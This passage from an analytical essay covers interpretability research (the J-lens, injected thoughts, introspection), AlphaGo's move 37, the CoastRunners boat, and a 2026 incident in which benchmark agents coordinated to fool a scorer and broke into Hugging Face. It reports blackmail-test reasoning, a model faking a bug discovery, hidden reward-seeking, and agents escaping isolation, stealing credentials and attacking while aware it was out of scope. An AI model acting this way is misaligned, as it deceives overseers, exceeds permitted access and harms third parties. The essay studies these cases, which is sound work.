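The averaging matters because almost any state can lead to almost any word in some context. If a prompt says "write 'spider' if the answer is 8", the model's representation of 8 will make the word "spider" more likely. That connection exists only in that prompt, so it hardly affects an average over a thousand others.

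Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations one can make by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of the model's activations accounts for less than a tenth of their variation.

The words that the lens picks out often appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In one test, the model had to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it wrote "crookedly", the top words in the middle layers were related to arithmetic, followed by "nine", and then "seven" in later layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens picked out 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. A model might therefore be able to report its intermediate results, but not how it added 4 and 17.

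The researchers tested whether the model uses these words by swapping them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens picked out "spider", which is not in the prompt. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps changed the answer to one that fitted the new step in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

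Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number. If the "spider" direction already contained some of "8", so that the researchers had swapped the answers without meaning to, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth in the network.

The researchers also represented the middle step without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. They split the result into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the outside part changed it in 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when they prevented the outside part from affecting the J-space at later layers. For questions of this kind, the J-space therefore carries most of the influence, although it contains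 a small share of the activity.

### What the model does without it

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that we are unaware of, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once, so that we can report it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space does a similar job. They take no position on whether a model has experiences.

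Their best evidence is that only some tasks depend on the J-space. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a word in the lens, like information found by a probe, may play no part in the task.

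A model that continues text with regular line breaks must keep track of how long the lines are. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, not counting those for words the model was about to say. The most extensive version of this removal reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. On school mathematics problems, it lost much less accuracy if it could write out its working than if it had to answer directly. This fits the results on clues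 that take work to use, because a model that writes down an intermediate result has less need to hold it internally.

It also limits what the J-lens can reveal. Gurnee and colleagues accept that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might, like the line breaks, never pass through the J-space. The lens also works only with single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express.

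### What the invited commentators disputed

Anthropic published three invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, were enthusiastic but listed several differences between language models and the brain. One is that activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, whereas a language model passes information in one direction through its layers for each token. They also said that the original paper had not yet demonstrated "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace.

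In response to a draft by Dehaene and Naccache, the Anthropic team gave the model a blend of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of an all-or-none transition but still think ignition has not been fully shown.

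Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study AI consciousness, find strong evidence for a set of representations that the model can report and reason with. They are less convinced that these form a single stream, as a workspace requires. The model might have one set of accessible states for arithmetic and another for creative writing, with little influence between them. They also point out that the method selects directions by their effect on the output, so we should expect those directions to have wide effects in the network even if they have nothing else in common.

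Neel Nanda's comments matter more to an investigator. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inside of language models, and he and two junior researchers repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They could change the model's reports, but the effect was weak. They failed to reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because they made a mistake or because the model was less capable.

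They found that swapping the answers worked better than swapping the middle steps on questions with an unstated middle step. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. The 17 percent difference in depth was meant to answer this objection for Claude, but the objection remains open for Qwen. He still finds the central claim convincing and expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

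### What the word "fake" might mean

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens on transcripts from safety tests, and the word "fake" appeared in three very different situations. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". In another, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results alleging misconduct at Anthropic, and the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", among other words. In a third, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" as the model wrote the word "add".

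The natural readings are that the model believed its situation was staged, believed the search results were forged, and intended to forge something itself. The lens produced the same word for both beliefs and the intention. It identifies a concept but not the rest of the proposition or the model's attitude to that proposition, both of which Chalmers wanted a thought log to include. The researchers inferred these from the surrounding text.

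Even in the case of the invented bug, "fake" could have been part of the plan or only a judgement on what the model was doing. Replacing it with "genuine" might help show which it was. If the word was part of the plan, the model should stop inventing a bug or add something different. If it was only a judgement, the model should carry on as before.

In 180 runs of the blackmail test without intervention, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and related words from the model's internal activity. With these removed, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognising the test was one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one, since it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs.

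Nanda thinks this experiment is less clear than it looks, because removing the direction for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write "fictional", and anything it writes affects what it does next. The behaviour might therefore have changed because a sentence was missing from the written reasoning. A useful control would be to block words like "fictional" in the output without changing the activations, and see whether blackmail becomes as common as it did when the direction was removed. Nanda still expects some of the effect to be real.

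Identifying a model's goals from its internal activity is also difficult. In an earlier study, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored it, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in the model's J-lens readout even when the user asked only for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in the readout of a comparison model without this training. Nanda was impressed, because finding the hidden objective had taken researchers considerable effort. But he also warns that narrow training can leave a model thinking about its training topic all the time. The words show that something about reward is active, but an investigator would still have to establish that the model was pursuing reward.

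### Having a model describe activations

A sentence describing an activation would be more informative than a list of words. The simplest way to get one is to copy the activation from one prompt into another that asks for a description. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites two studies in which researchers inserted activations into prompts with wording such as "Sure, I'll summarize your message" and let the model continue.

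A natural language autoencoder uses training to improve such descriptions. It turns an activation into prose, whereas a sparse autoencoder turns it into a list of features. A second network then rebuilds the activation from the prose alone. If the result is close to the original, the prose must contain much of the activation's information.

But the description could still mislead a reader. The two networks might develop a private code in which mentioning a storm means that the user is angry. Or the description might include an invented detail that the second network has learned to ignore. The networks could score well at rebuilding activations despite either problem.

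Comparing the descriptions with another method gives a separate check. Gurnee and colleagues compared their lens with natural language autoencoders on signs that a model knew it was being tested, and the results agreed. Nanda considers this some support for both methods, but he notes that both rely on how the model represents its vocabulary, so they may share some errors. He also isn't sure that such descriptions are reliable enough to use as the correct answers when assessing other tools.

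A more direct check is to alter an activation in a known way and see whether the description changes to match. Researchers can also apply this check to a model's descriptions of itself.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* plants a thought in a Claude model using a pattern of activations for a word. The paper obtains this pattern by prompting the model with "Tell me about" followed by the word, recording its activations just before it answers, and subtracting the average activations for many other words.

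They then told the model that they might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. In some trials they added the pattern for one of 50 randomly chosen words while the model read the question and replied, and in others they added nothing. When they injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

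To count as introspective, a report had to meet four criteria. It had to be accurate, and it had to depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The influence had to be internal, which rules out a report from a model that notices it keeps writing about bread and infers that it is thinking about bread. Finally, the model had to represent the state as its own, and not just be more likely to say a certain word.

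Guessing doesn't explain the results well. The visible text was the same with or without an injection, so it didn't reveal the word. Opus 4.1 also reported noticing an injected thought before it had written anything related to the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own output. With the most effective layer and strength of injection, it succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never reported an injected thought, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

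To test whether injecting a pattern made the model more likely to say yes to anything, the researchers injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. It didn't say yes more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because that let it mention a word it was disposed to say. In another version, the researchers invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word either way. Opus 4.1 still reported the injected thought in 18% of 50 trials.

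These controls are strong evidence that the reports sometimes depend on the model's internal state. The paper acknowledges that they don't directly establish the fourth criterion. A narrow mechanism that detects unusual activations might be enough to produce the "yes", and the injected pattern would then supply the word. The test is also artificial, since nobody injects patterns into a model in ordinary use.

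A denial is much weaker evidence than a positive report. Suppose that 100 runs contain an injected thought and 100 do not, and that the model denies noticing anything whenever it fails to detect one. It will report a thought 20 times and be right each time, but 80 of its 180 denials will be wrong. A similar weakness in detecting its own motives would make even a model's sincere denial of a hidden motive poor evidence.

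Gurnee and colleagues later used a variant of the experiment on Sonnet 4.5. They wrote the start of the model's reply, in which it claimed to notice a thought, and left the model to name the thought. When they injected nothing, its most likely answer was "elephant". The J-lens showed that "elephant" was already active while the model read the question, so even an answer that seemed made up may have reflected something in its activations.

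When researchers injected a J-lens direction, such as the one for "lightning", into the question, the model named that concept in most trials. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best transmit J-space content between tokens reduced the rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads had no such effect. This supports the view that the model's report draws on its earlier internal states. The experiment doesn't test whether the model would have noticed the thought unprompted, because the researchers wrote the part of the reply about noticing it.

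### Reports about reasons

Naming an injected concept is very different from explaining a decision. The closest test of explaining decisions that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites is by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to random weights. For instance, a model might learn to count the rent of a flat three times as heavily as its size. The models could then state their weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their reports.

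This is encouraging, but a model could know its general tendencies without knowing what produced a particular decision. Researchers also disagree about how special this self-knowledge is. Binder and colleagues found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, and concluded that they have privileged access to themselves. Song and colleagues reply that a model predicts any similar model well, and predicts itself best because it is most similar to itself. They would call a process introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation, which excludes carefully reading a transcript, since an outsider can do that too.

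A model's internal activity can also conflict with what it writes. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then inserted the option it had rejected into its reply. The J-lens immediately showed "BUT" in capital letters, much more strongly than when they inserted the option the model preferred. Yet in 88% of cases the model then argued for the inserted option, so someone who read only the reply would have been wrong about which option it preferred.

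In the introspection experiments, researchers showed Opus 4.1 a sentence unrelated to bread, asked what word came to mind, and similarly filled in "bread" as its answer. When they asked whether it had meant to say that, it replied that it was an accident. When they reran the conversation and injected the pattern for "bread" before the answer, the model accepted the word as its own. Injecting the pattern only after the answer did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to have checked the word against its earlier activations, much as people check what they said against what they meant to say.

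After accepting the word, the model explained it by making up a connection between bread and the sentence, although the real cause was the injected pattern. If an investigator asks an agent whether it meant to delete a file, a "yes" could likewise depend on a real internal state while the reason the agent gives is a rationalisation.

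## Kinds of unexpected action, and AlphaGo's move 37

People usually ask why a machine did something when they had expected it to do something else. A machine can surprise even its programmer, who may know every rule in the program without knowing what the rules will produce. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) responded to the objection that machines can't surprise us because they only do what their programmers tell them to do. He traced the objection to Ada Lovelace, who wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing answered that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he hadn't worked out what to expect, or had done so carelessly. He thought the objection assumes that anyone who knows a fact sees at once everything that follows from it.

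Turing's example was a small program on the computer at Manchester. When someone typed in a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Nobody would explain those replies by what the program wanted, so surprising behaviour is not by itself evidence of thought. Turing also expected that the teacher of a machine that learns would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. One of AlphaGo's creators later described the same position, saying that they had programmed it to play Go but had no idea what moves it would come up with.

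### Four explanations of a surprise

Suppose a driver expects her navigation system to choose the motorway, but it sends her down a country lane. The table gives four possible explanations and the evidence that would support each.

| Explanation | In this case | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | It added up the journey times wrongly | The same data, added up correctly, favour the motorway |
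| Better reasoning than hers | It compared more routes than she could, and the lane is quicker | The lane proves quicker over many trips |
| A goal she didn't expect | Somebody set it to avoid tolls | It chooses the motorway when there is no toll |
| A false belief | Its map shows a bridge that has collapsed | It chooses the motorway once somebody corrects the map |

A single good or bad result does little to show which explanation is right. The driver may arrive early because the route happened to avoid an accident on the motorway that the system knew nothing about. More than one explanation can also apply, since a system may reason perfectly well from a wrong map. Turing called mistakes caused by a fault in the machinery, such as an electrical fault, "errors of functioning". Replacing the faulty part fixes these, but not what he called "errors of conclusion", which a machine in perfect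 working order can make when its method leads to a false result.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, won four of its five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. From the intentional stance, we could have predicted that it would try to win. But we can explain its moves in more detail by describing the two neural networks and the search that produced them.

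The policy network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict human play, using about 30 million moves from 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played online. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. It learned to do this from games that AlphaGo played against itself.

The search combines the two. It follows one possible line of play after another, evaluates the position at the end of each, and uses the result to update its estimate for every move along the line. To decide which move to examine next, it picks the one with the highest score:

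Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the lines that began with this move, and P is the policy network's probability for it. N is the number of lines searched from the position so far, n is the number of those that began with this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P that the search has not examined much. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has examined most often.

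In an invented example, c is 5 and the favourite move has an average result of 0.48. Another move has a probability of only 0.0001, and the search has never tried it, so its average counts as 0. After 100 lines, the rare move scores 5 × 0.0001 × 10, or 0.005, and the search still does not try it. After a million lines, it scores 5 × 0.0001 × 1,000, or 0.5. The favourite's bonus is close to zero by then, so the search tries the rare move. If the result is 0.55, the search will keep returning to it, and AlphaGo may end up playing it.

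### Move 37

AlphaGo played black in the second game. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one) on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually avoid a shoulder hit that far out because it lets the opponent take the territory along the edge. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo's creative moves in this game surprised the expert commentators. Lee took an unusually long time to reply, and resigned after 211 moves.

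David Silver of DeepMind looked up AlphaGo's calculations and found that it had put the probability of a human playing move 37 at one in ten thousand. Because the network had learned from amateurs' games, this figure estimates how often players like them would choose such a move, although people often quote it as the chance that a professional would have played it.

Google Arts & Culture quotes a Go player who gives the same figure, one in ten thousand, and credits the move to a program free of human tradition and teaching. That description better fits later programs that learned without human games. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and the figure comes from that training.

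The formula also helps to rule out one possible explanation of the move, that AlphaGo was trying to unsettle Lee by playing something no human would. The low probability reduced the move's bonus, so it counted against the move. AlphaGo played it because the search found that it led to good positions.

A record of the search can therefore show which replies AlphaGo examined, how it rated the positions they led to, and how low those ratings would have had to be for it to play elsewhere. It doesn't show why the value network rated the positions as it did. A commentator might say that the stone gave Black influence in the centre, but the record contains only numbers, and the commentator's reason could be a rationalisation that happens to fit a good move.

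The network's training history gives a partial answer. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of such a move by playing against itself, since human games couldn't have taught it. She adds that the training involved chance, so another version trained on the same human games might never have tried such moves or learned their value. This explains how AlphaGo came to rate the move highly, but not what about the position makes the move good.

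Move 37 probably did come from better reasoning than the commentators' own, as is usually thought, but the result of the game is weak evidence for this. The professional An Younggil admired Lee's reply and thought control of the game changed hands several times before the end. Having strong programs play on from the same position many times, with and without the move, would provide stronger evidence.

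Move 167 in the same game surprised people for a different reason. It seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators took it for a blunder. But AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. Someone who assumed that it was playing to win by as much as possible would see mistakes where there were none. An Younggil suggested that a slack-looking move from AlphaGo might be better understood as a declaration of victory.

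### Game four

Lee won the fourth game after his move 78, a white stone in the middle of the board, turned the game in his favour. By AlphaGo's estimate, the chance of a human playing that move was also about one in ten thousand. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. The value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70% at that point, and the estimate fell sharply only at around move 87.

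For about eight moves, then, AlphaGo was playing on a false estimate of its position. This could have happened because, under the formula, the search explores very few lines following a reply to which the policy network assigns such a low probability, and may miss what follows from it. In game two, the search had selected one of AlphaGo's own moves despite an equally low probability. I don't know of a published search record that would confirm this explanation for game four, but DeepMind could have tested it by making the search examine Lee's move thoroughly beforehand. If AlphaGo had then rated its position lower and played differently, neglect of that move would be the likely cause of the false estimate.

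This was both a mistake and a false belief, because an error in the search left AlphaGo with a wrong estimate, which then led to bad moves. Hassabis had written that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, and explained that he meant only the output of the value network. But that output could be wrong about the position, and AlphaGo used it to choose its moves. That is most of what a belief has to do to explain why AlphaGo played on as though it was winning. It doesn't follow that AlphaGo had beliefs about anything else, such as who Lee was.

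### Understanding reasons that were never in words

AlphaGo produced no chain of thought, so there were no sentences to compare with its calculations. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its reasoning is still not entirely alien, since McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts from its activations.

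Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack. They consider move 37 a prominent example of machine knowledge that people didn't have. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move, because the disagreement probably depended on something the program had learned late in training.

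For each position, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse one it had rejected. They recorded the activations at each step t, calling them z⁺ in the preferred line and z⁻ in the other, and looked for a pattern v with as few active entries as possible such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The product v · z measures how strongly the pattern is present. For example, if AlphaZero preferred one line because its pieces became more active, v might measure that activity. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

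Many patterns found in this way fit only one position, so the researchers tested whether each one could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of a pattern's positions, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the patterns. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining patterns because these were not clearly better represented in AlphaZero's games than in games between human grandmasters. However, this comparison measures what people play, and a grandmaster might understand an idea but seldom get the chance to use it.

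Finally, they tried to teach 13 concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The players received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
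|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were only four players and the puzzles varied in difficulty. They also concede that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped test this.

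The improvement is probably real, but it is also much less certain than the reported standard error implies. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But if we treat each concept as one observation, eight gains, two losses and three with no change, averaging 0.85, imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

One of the puzzles shows what the players could learn. A grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, then retreated to e3. This seemingly wasted move weakened the defence of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. Because of that weakness, AlphaZero could successfully give up its queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. White is better after the sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

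This is a good explanation of the bishop's detour. It identifies the fact the plan depended on and implies that the plan would have failed if Black had left the pawn alone. A human had to put the explanation into words, but the calculations support it. The general concept is harder to state. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, and warn that this may not capture it fully. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

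So people can understand some reasoning that was never expressed in words, at least well enough to use it. Much human expertise is also wordless at first, since a strong player often sees that a move is right before she can say why. But the people who learned this reasoning were world champions, studying a game in which a program can check every answer. An engineer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file has no similar set of puzzles to learn from.

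### A boat that went round in circles

OpenAI trained an agent by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as the reward. The agent did not need to finish the race to score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how it found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

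The agent's circling doesn't seem to be cheating, though we might well call it that if a person did it in a race. Cheating means knowingly breaking a rule, and there is no sign that the agent represented any rule about finishing. The game gave points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but DeepMind (2020) explains that rewarding the targets made going in circles the best strategy. Circling was not a mistake by the standard the agent was trained on, and we don't need to suppose that the agent had a false belief about where the finish was.

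The remaining possibility is that the agent had a goal the observers didn't expect. The reward explains why training produced the circling, but it doesn't show that the agent wanted points. The agent might only have acquired a habit of steering towards those targets, much as the program in CoinRun had learned to go to the end of the level and not to the coin. OpenAI could have tested this by making the three targets worthless, putting more valuable ones elsewhere, and watching what the agent did without further training. If it had kept circling in the lagoon, that would have shown that it wasn't aiming at points as such.

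OpenAI suggested training such agents to imitate human players, who nearly always try to finish the course. The boat would then probably finish too, but that wouldn't show that it had learned a rule. To show that it was cheating, we would need evidence that it represented the rule and that its behaviour depended on that representation, for example if it cut a corner only when no referee was watching. The boat's circling isn't evidence of either.

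## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: inferring motives from transcripts

The boat in CoastRunners left no written reasoning, so we can't tell whether it represented any rule that it was breaking. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, left transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. Some agents wrote that what they were doing was not allowed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used these transcripts to work out why the agents acted as they did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's account.

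### What happened

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can break into a program through a specified weakness. An agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data it is supposed to get only by breaking in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

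On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible set up a message board that other agents could read. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days to send more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, and about 700 of them took part. They obtained credentials and some private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

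### Answers the agents thought they couldn't use

By the time the agents attacked Hugging Face, they had already found another way to get the flags, so a plan to steal the answers to their tasks does not easily explain the attack. According to Greenblatt's own summary of the investigation (2026), agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates the flags, which gave every agent a way to cheat within four hours.

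Wijk and colleagues attribute what the agents did next to a false belief that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. The agents' instructions stated that they would fail if they used any method other than the specified weakness, and some agents had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which would leave no proper way to obtain the flag in those tasks.

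In fact, OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. The table shows what we would expect an agent to do once it could produce its flag, depending on what it wanted and believed.

| What the agent wants | What it believes about the scorer | What we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| A passing score | It checks only the flag | It submits the flag and stops |
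| A passing score | It also reads the transcript | It looks for a way to make the flag seem properly obtained |
| To do the task as set | Either | It ignores the flag and keeps working on the weakness, or reports that the task is impossible |

Most of the activity on the board before the attack was aimed at fooling the scorer. This would have baffled anyone who knew how OpenAI really scored the test and assumed that the agents knew too. The agents' false belief about the scoring explains it, just as a wrong map explains a navigation system's wrong directions.

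The belief was also reasonable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the public version of ExploitGym does check how an agent got its flag. OpenAI calls the episode a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned about how the test worked to score well, but got it wrong.

The agents didn't have to be certain about the check to act on it. In one message that OpenAI quotes, an agent warns only that the flag "may fail" the check. Suppose an agent can submit only once, has days of computing time left, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the scorer reads transcripts. It loses little by first looking for a safer way to pass. The transcripts therefore support the claim that agents took the check seriously enough to plan around it, but not that they all firmly believed in it.

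### Avoiding the right answer

The best evidence for the belief is that agents avoided seeing the correct answer, the flag. They thought the scorer would look for the first place the flag appeared in the transcript, and would disqualify an agent that had seen it before breaking in. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look at theirs. One agent asked whether a new trick for faking a command's output could produce a flag. The agent that had announced the trick told it to test something harmless first, in case a failure poisoned it. An agent that expected the scorer to check only the flag would have had no reason to do any of this.

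Being poisoned also seems to have affected what agents would risk. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so other agents recruited volunteers that were poisoned or had little budget left. One poisoned agent with a very large budget left hesitated to give it up, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The belief about the scorer connects this decision with the avoidance of flags and the attempts to fake transcripts, which is what an explanation by belief and desire should do under Bennett's test.

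These cases are anecdotes, but investigators could test the connection more systematically without rerunning any model. If the belief mattered, poisoned agents should have volunteered more often than other agents with the same budget left.

Another agent planned to interfere with the scoring process in a way that might show the other agents how the scoring worked. Shortly before submitting, it wrote that the interference could help in less than 5% of cases, while the risk to its own task was perhaps more than 20%. It then deleted the script for the interference. The deletion matched its written reasoning. Different estimates would have supported a different choice, but nobody changed them to test whether the agent would then have acted differently.

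### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Even if the agents wanted to fool the scorer, they might have attacked Hugging Face for some other reason. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
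| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol judged that information about the scorer was the main motive for around 60 of the 100 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the attack "wasn't about stealing the answers", which is too simple if 89 of the 100 had some interest in them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, by contrast, describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. But OpenAI also accepts, in its shorter account, that many were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

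The two accounts differ partly because "solution" can mean either a flag or a record of how an agent properly obtained one. The agents already had flags, so they didn't need to steal those. But an agent that expected the scorer to check its method could still have used a record of another agent breaking in properly, and the same record might have revealed how the scorer worked. Many agents were confident, however, that their task had no proper solution. For them, wanting to learn how the scorer worked is the better explanation.

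The figure of 97 is weaker evidence of why agents joined than it seems. Nobody labelled the agents that stayed out, and if they were just as interested in the scorer, that interest can't explain why some agents joined and others didn't. There were also few of them to study, because over 90% of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. Nor are the 97 independent of one another, because the belief spread through the board. For instance, the agent that founded the board passed its notes to a successor with a warning that the scorer was strict.

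That successor provides better evidence. It organised much of the work on the board, and it hoped that Hugging Face's systems also ran the programs that agents had to break into, because agents could then replace those programs with easier ones. It sent other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Its behaviour changed when its belief did, although its goal stayed the same. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

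There is therefore good evidence that the attack grew out of the search for a way past the scorer, but weaker evidence about why any particular agent joined. Wijk and colleagues say that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, only a broad hope of finding something interesting.

### Knowing that it was out of bounds

The agents didn't think they had permission. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to check between 10 and 30 transcripts, and found that agents often wrote that their actions were not an intended part of the task. They found no agent that had concluded otherwise. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

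Under Ward and colleagues' test, access to Hugging Face's data was probably an intended means, since an agent that already had the information would not have needed to break in. The lack of permission was a side effect the agents foresaw. They still broke in intentionally in the ordinary sense, like the man who keeps pumping after he learns the water is poisoned.

Some agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe one that called the activity malicious, and OpenAI quotes others, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Among the agents that did take part, one thought of emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it. Yet the agent that vetoed it had itself found the stolen credentials and the flaw that began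 the attack. These agents had some scruples but applied them very unevenly.

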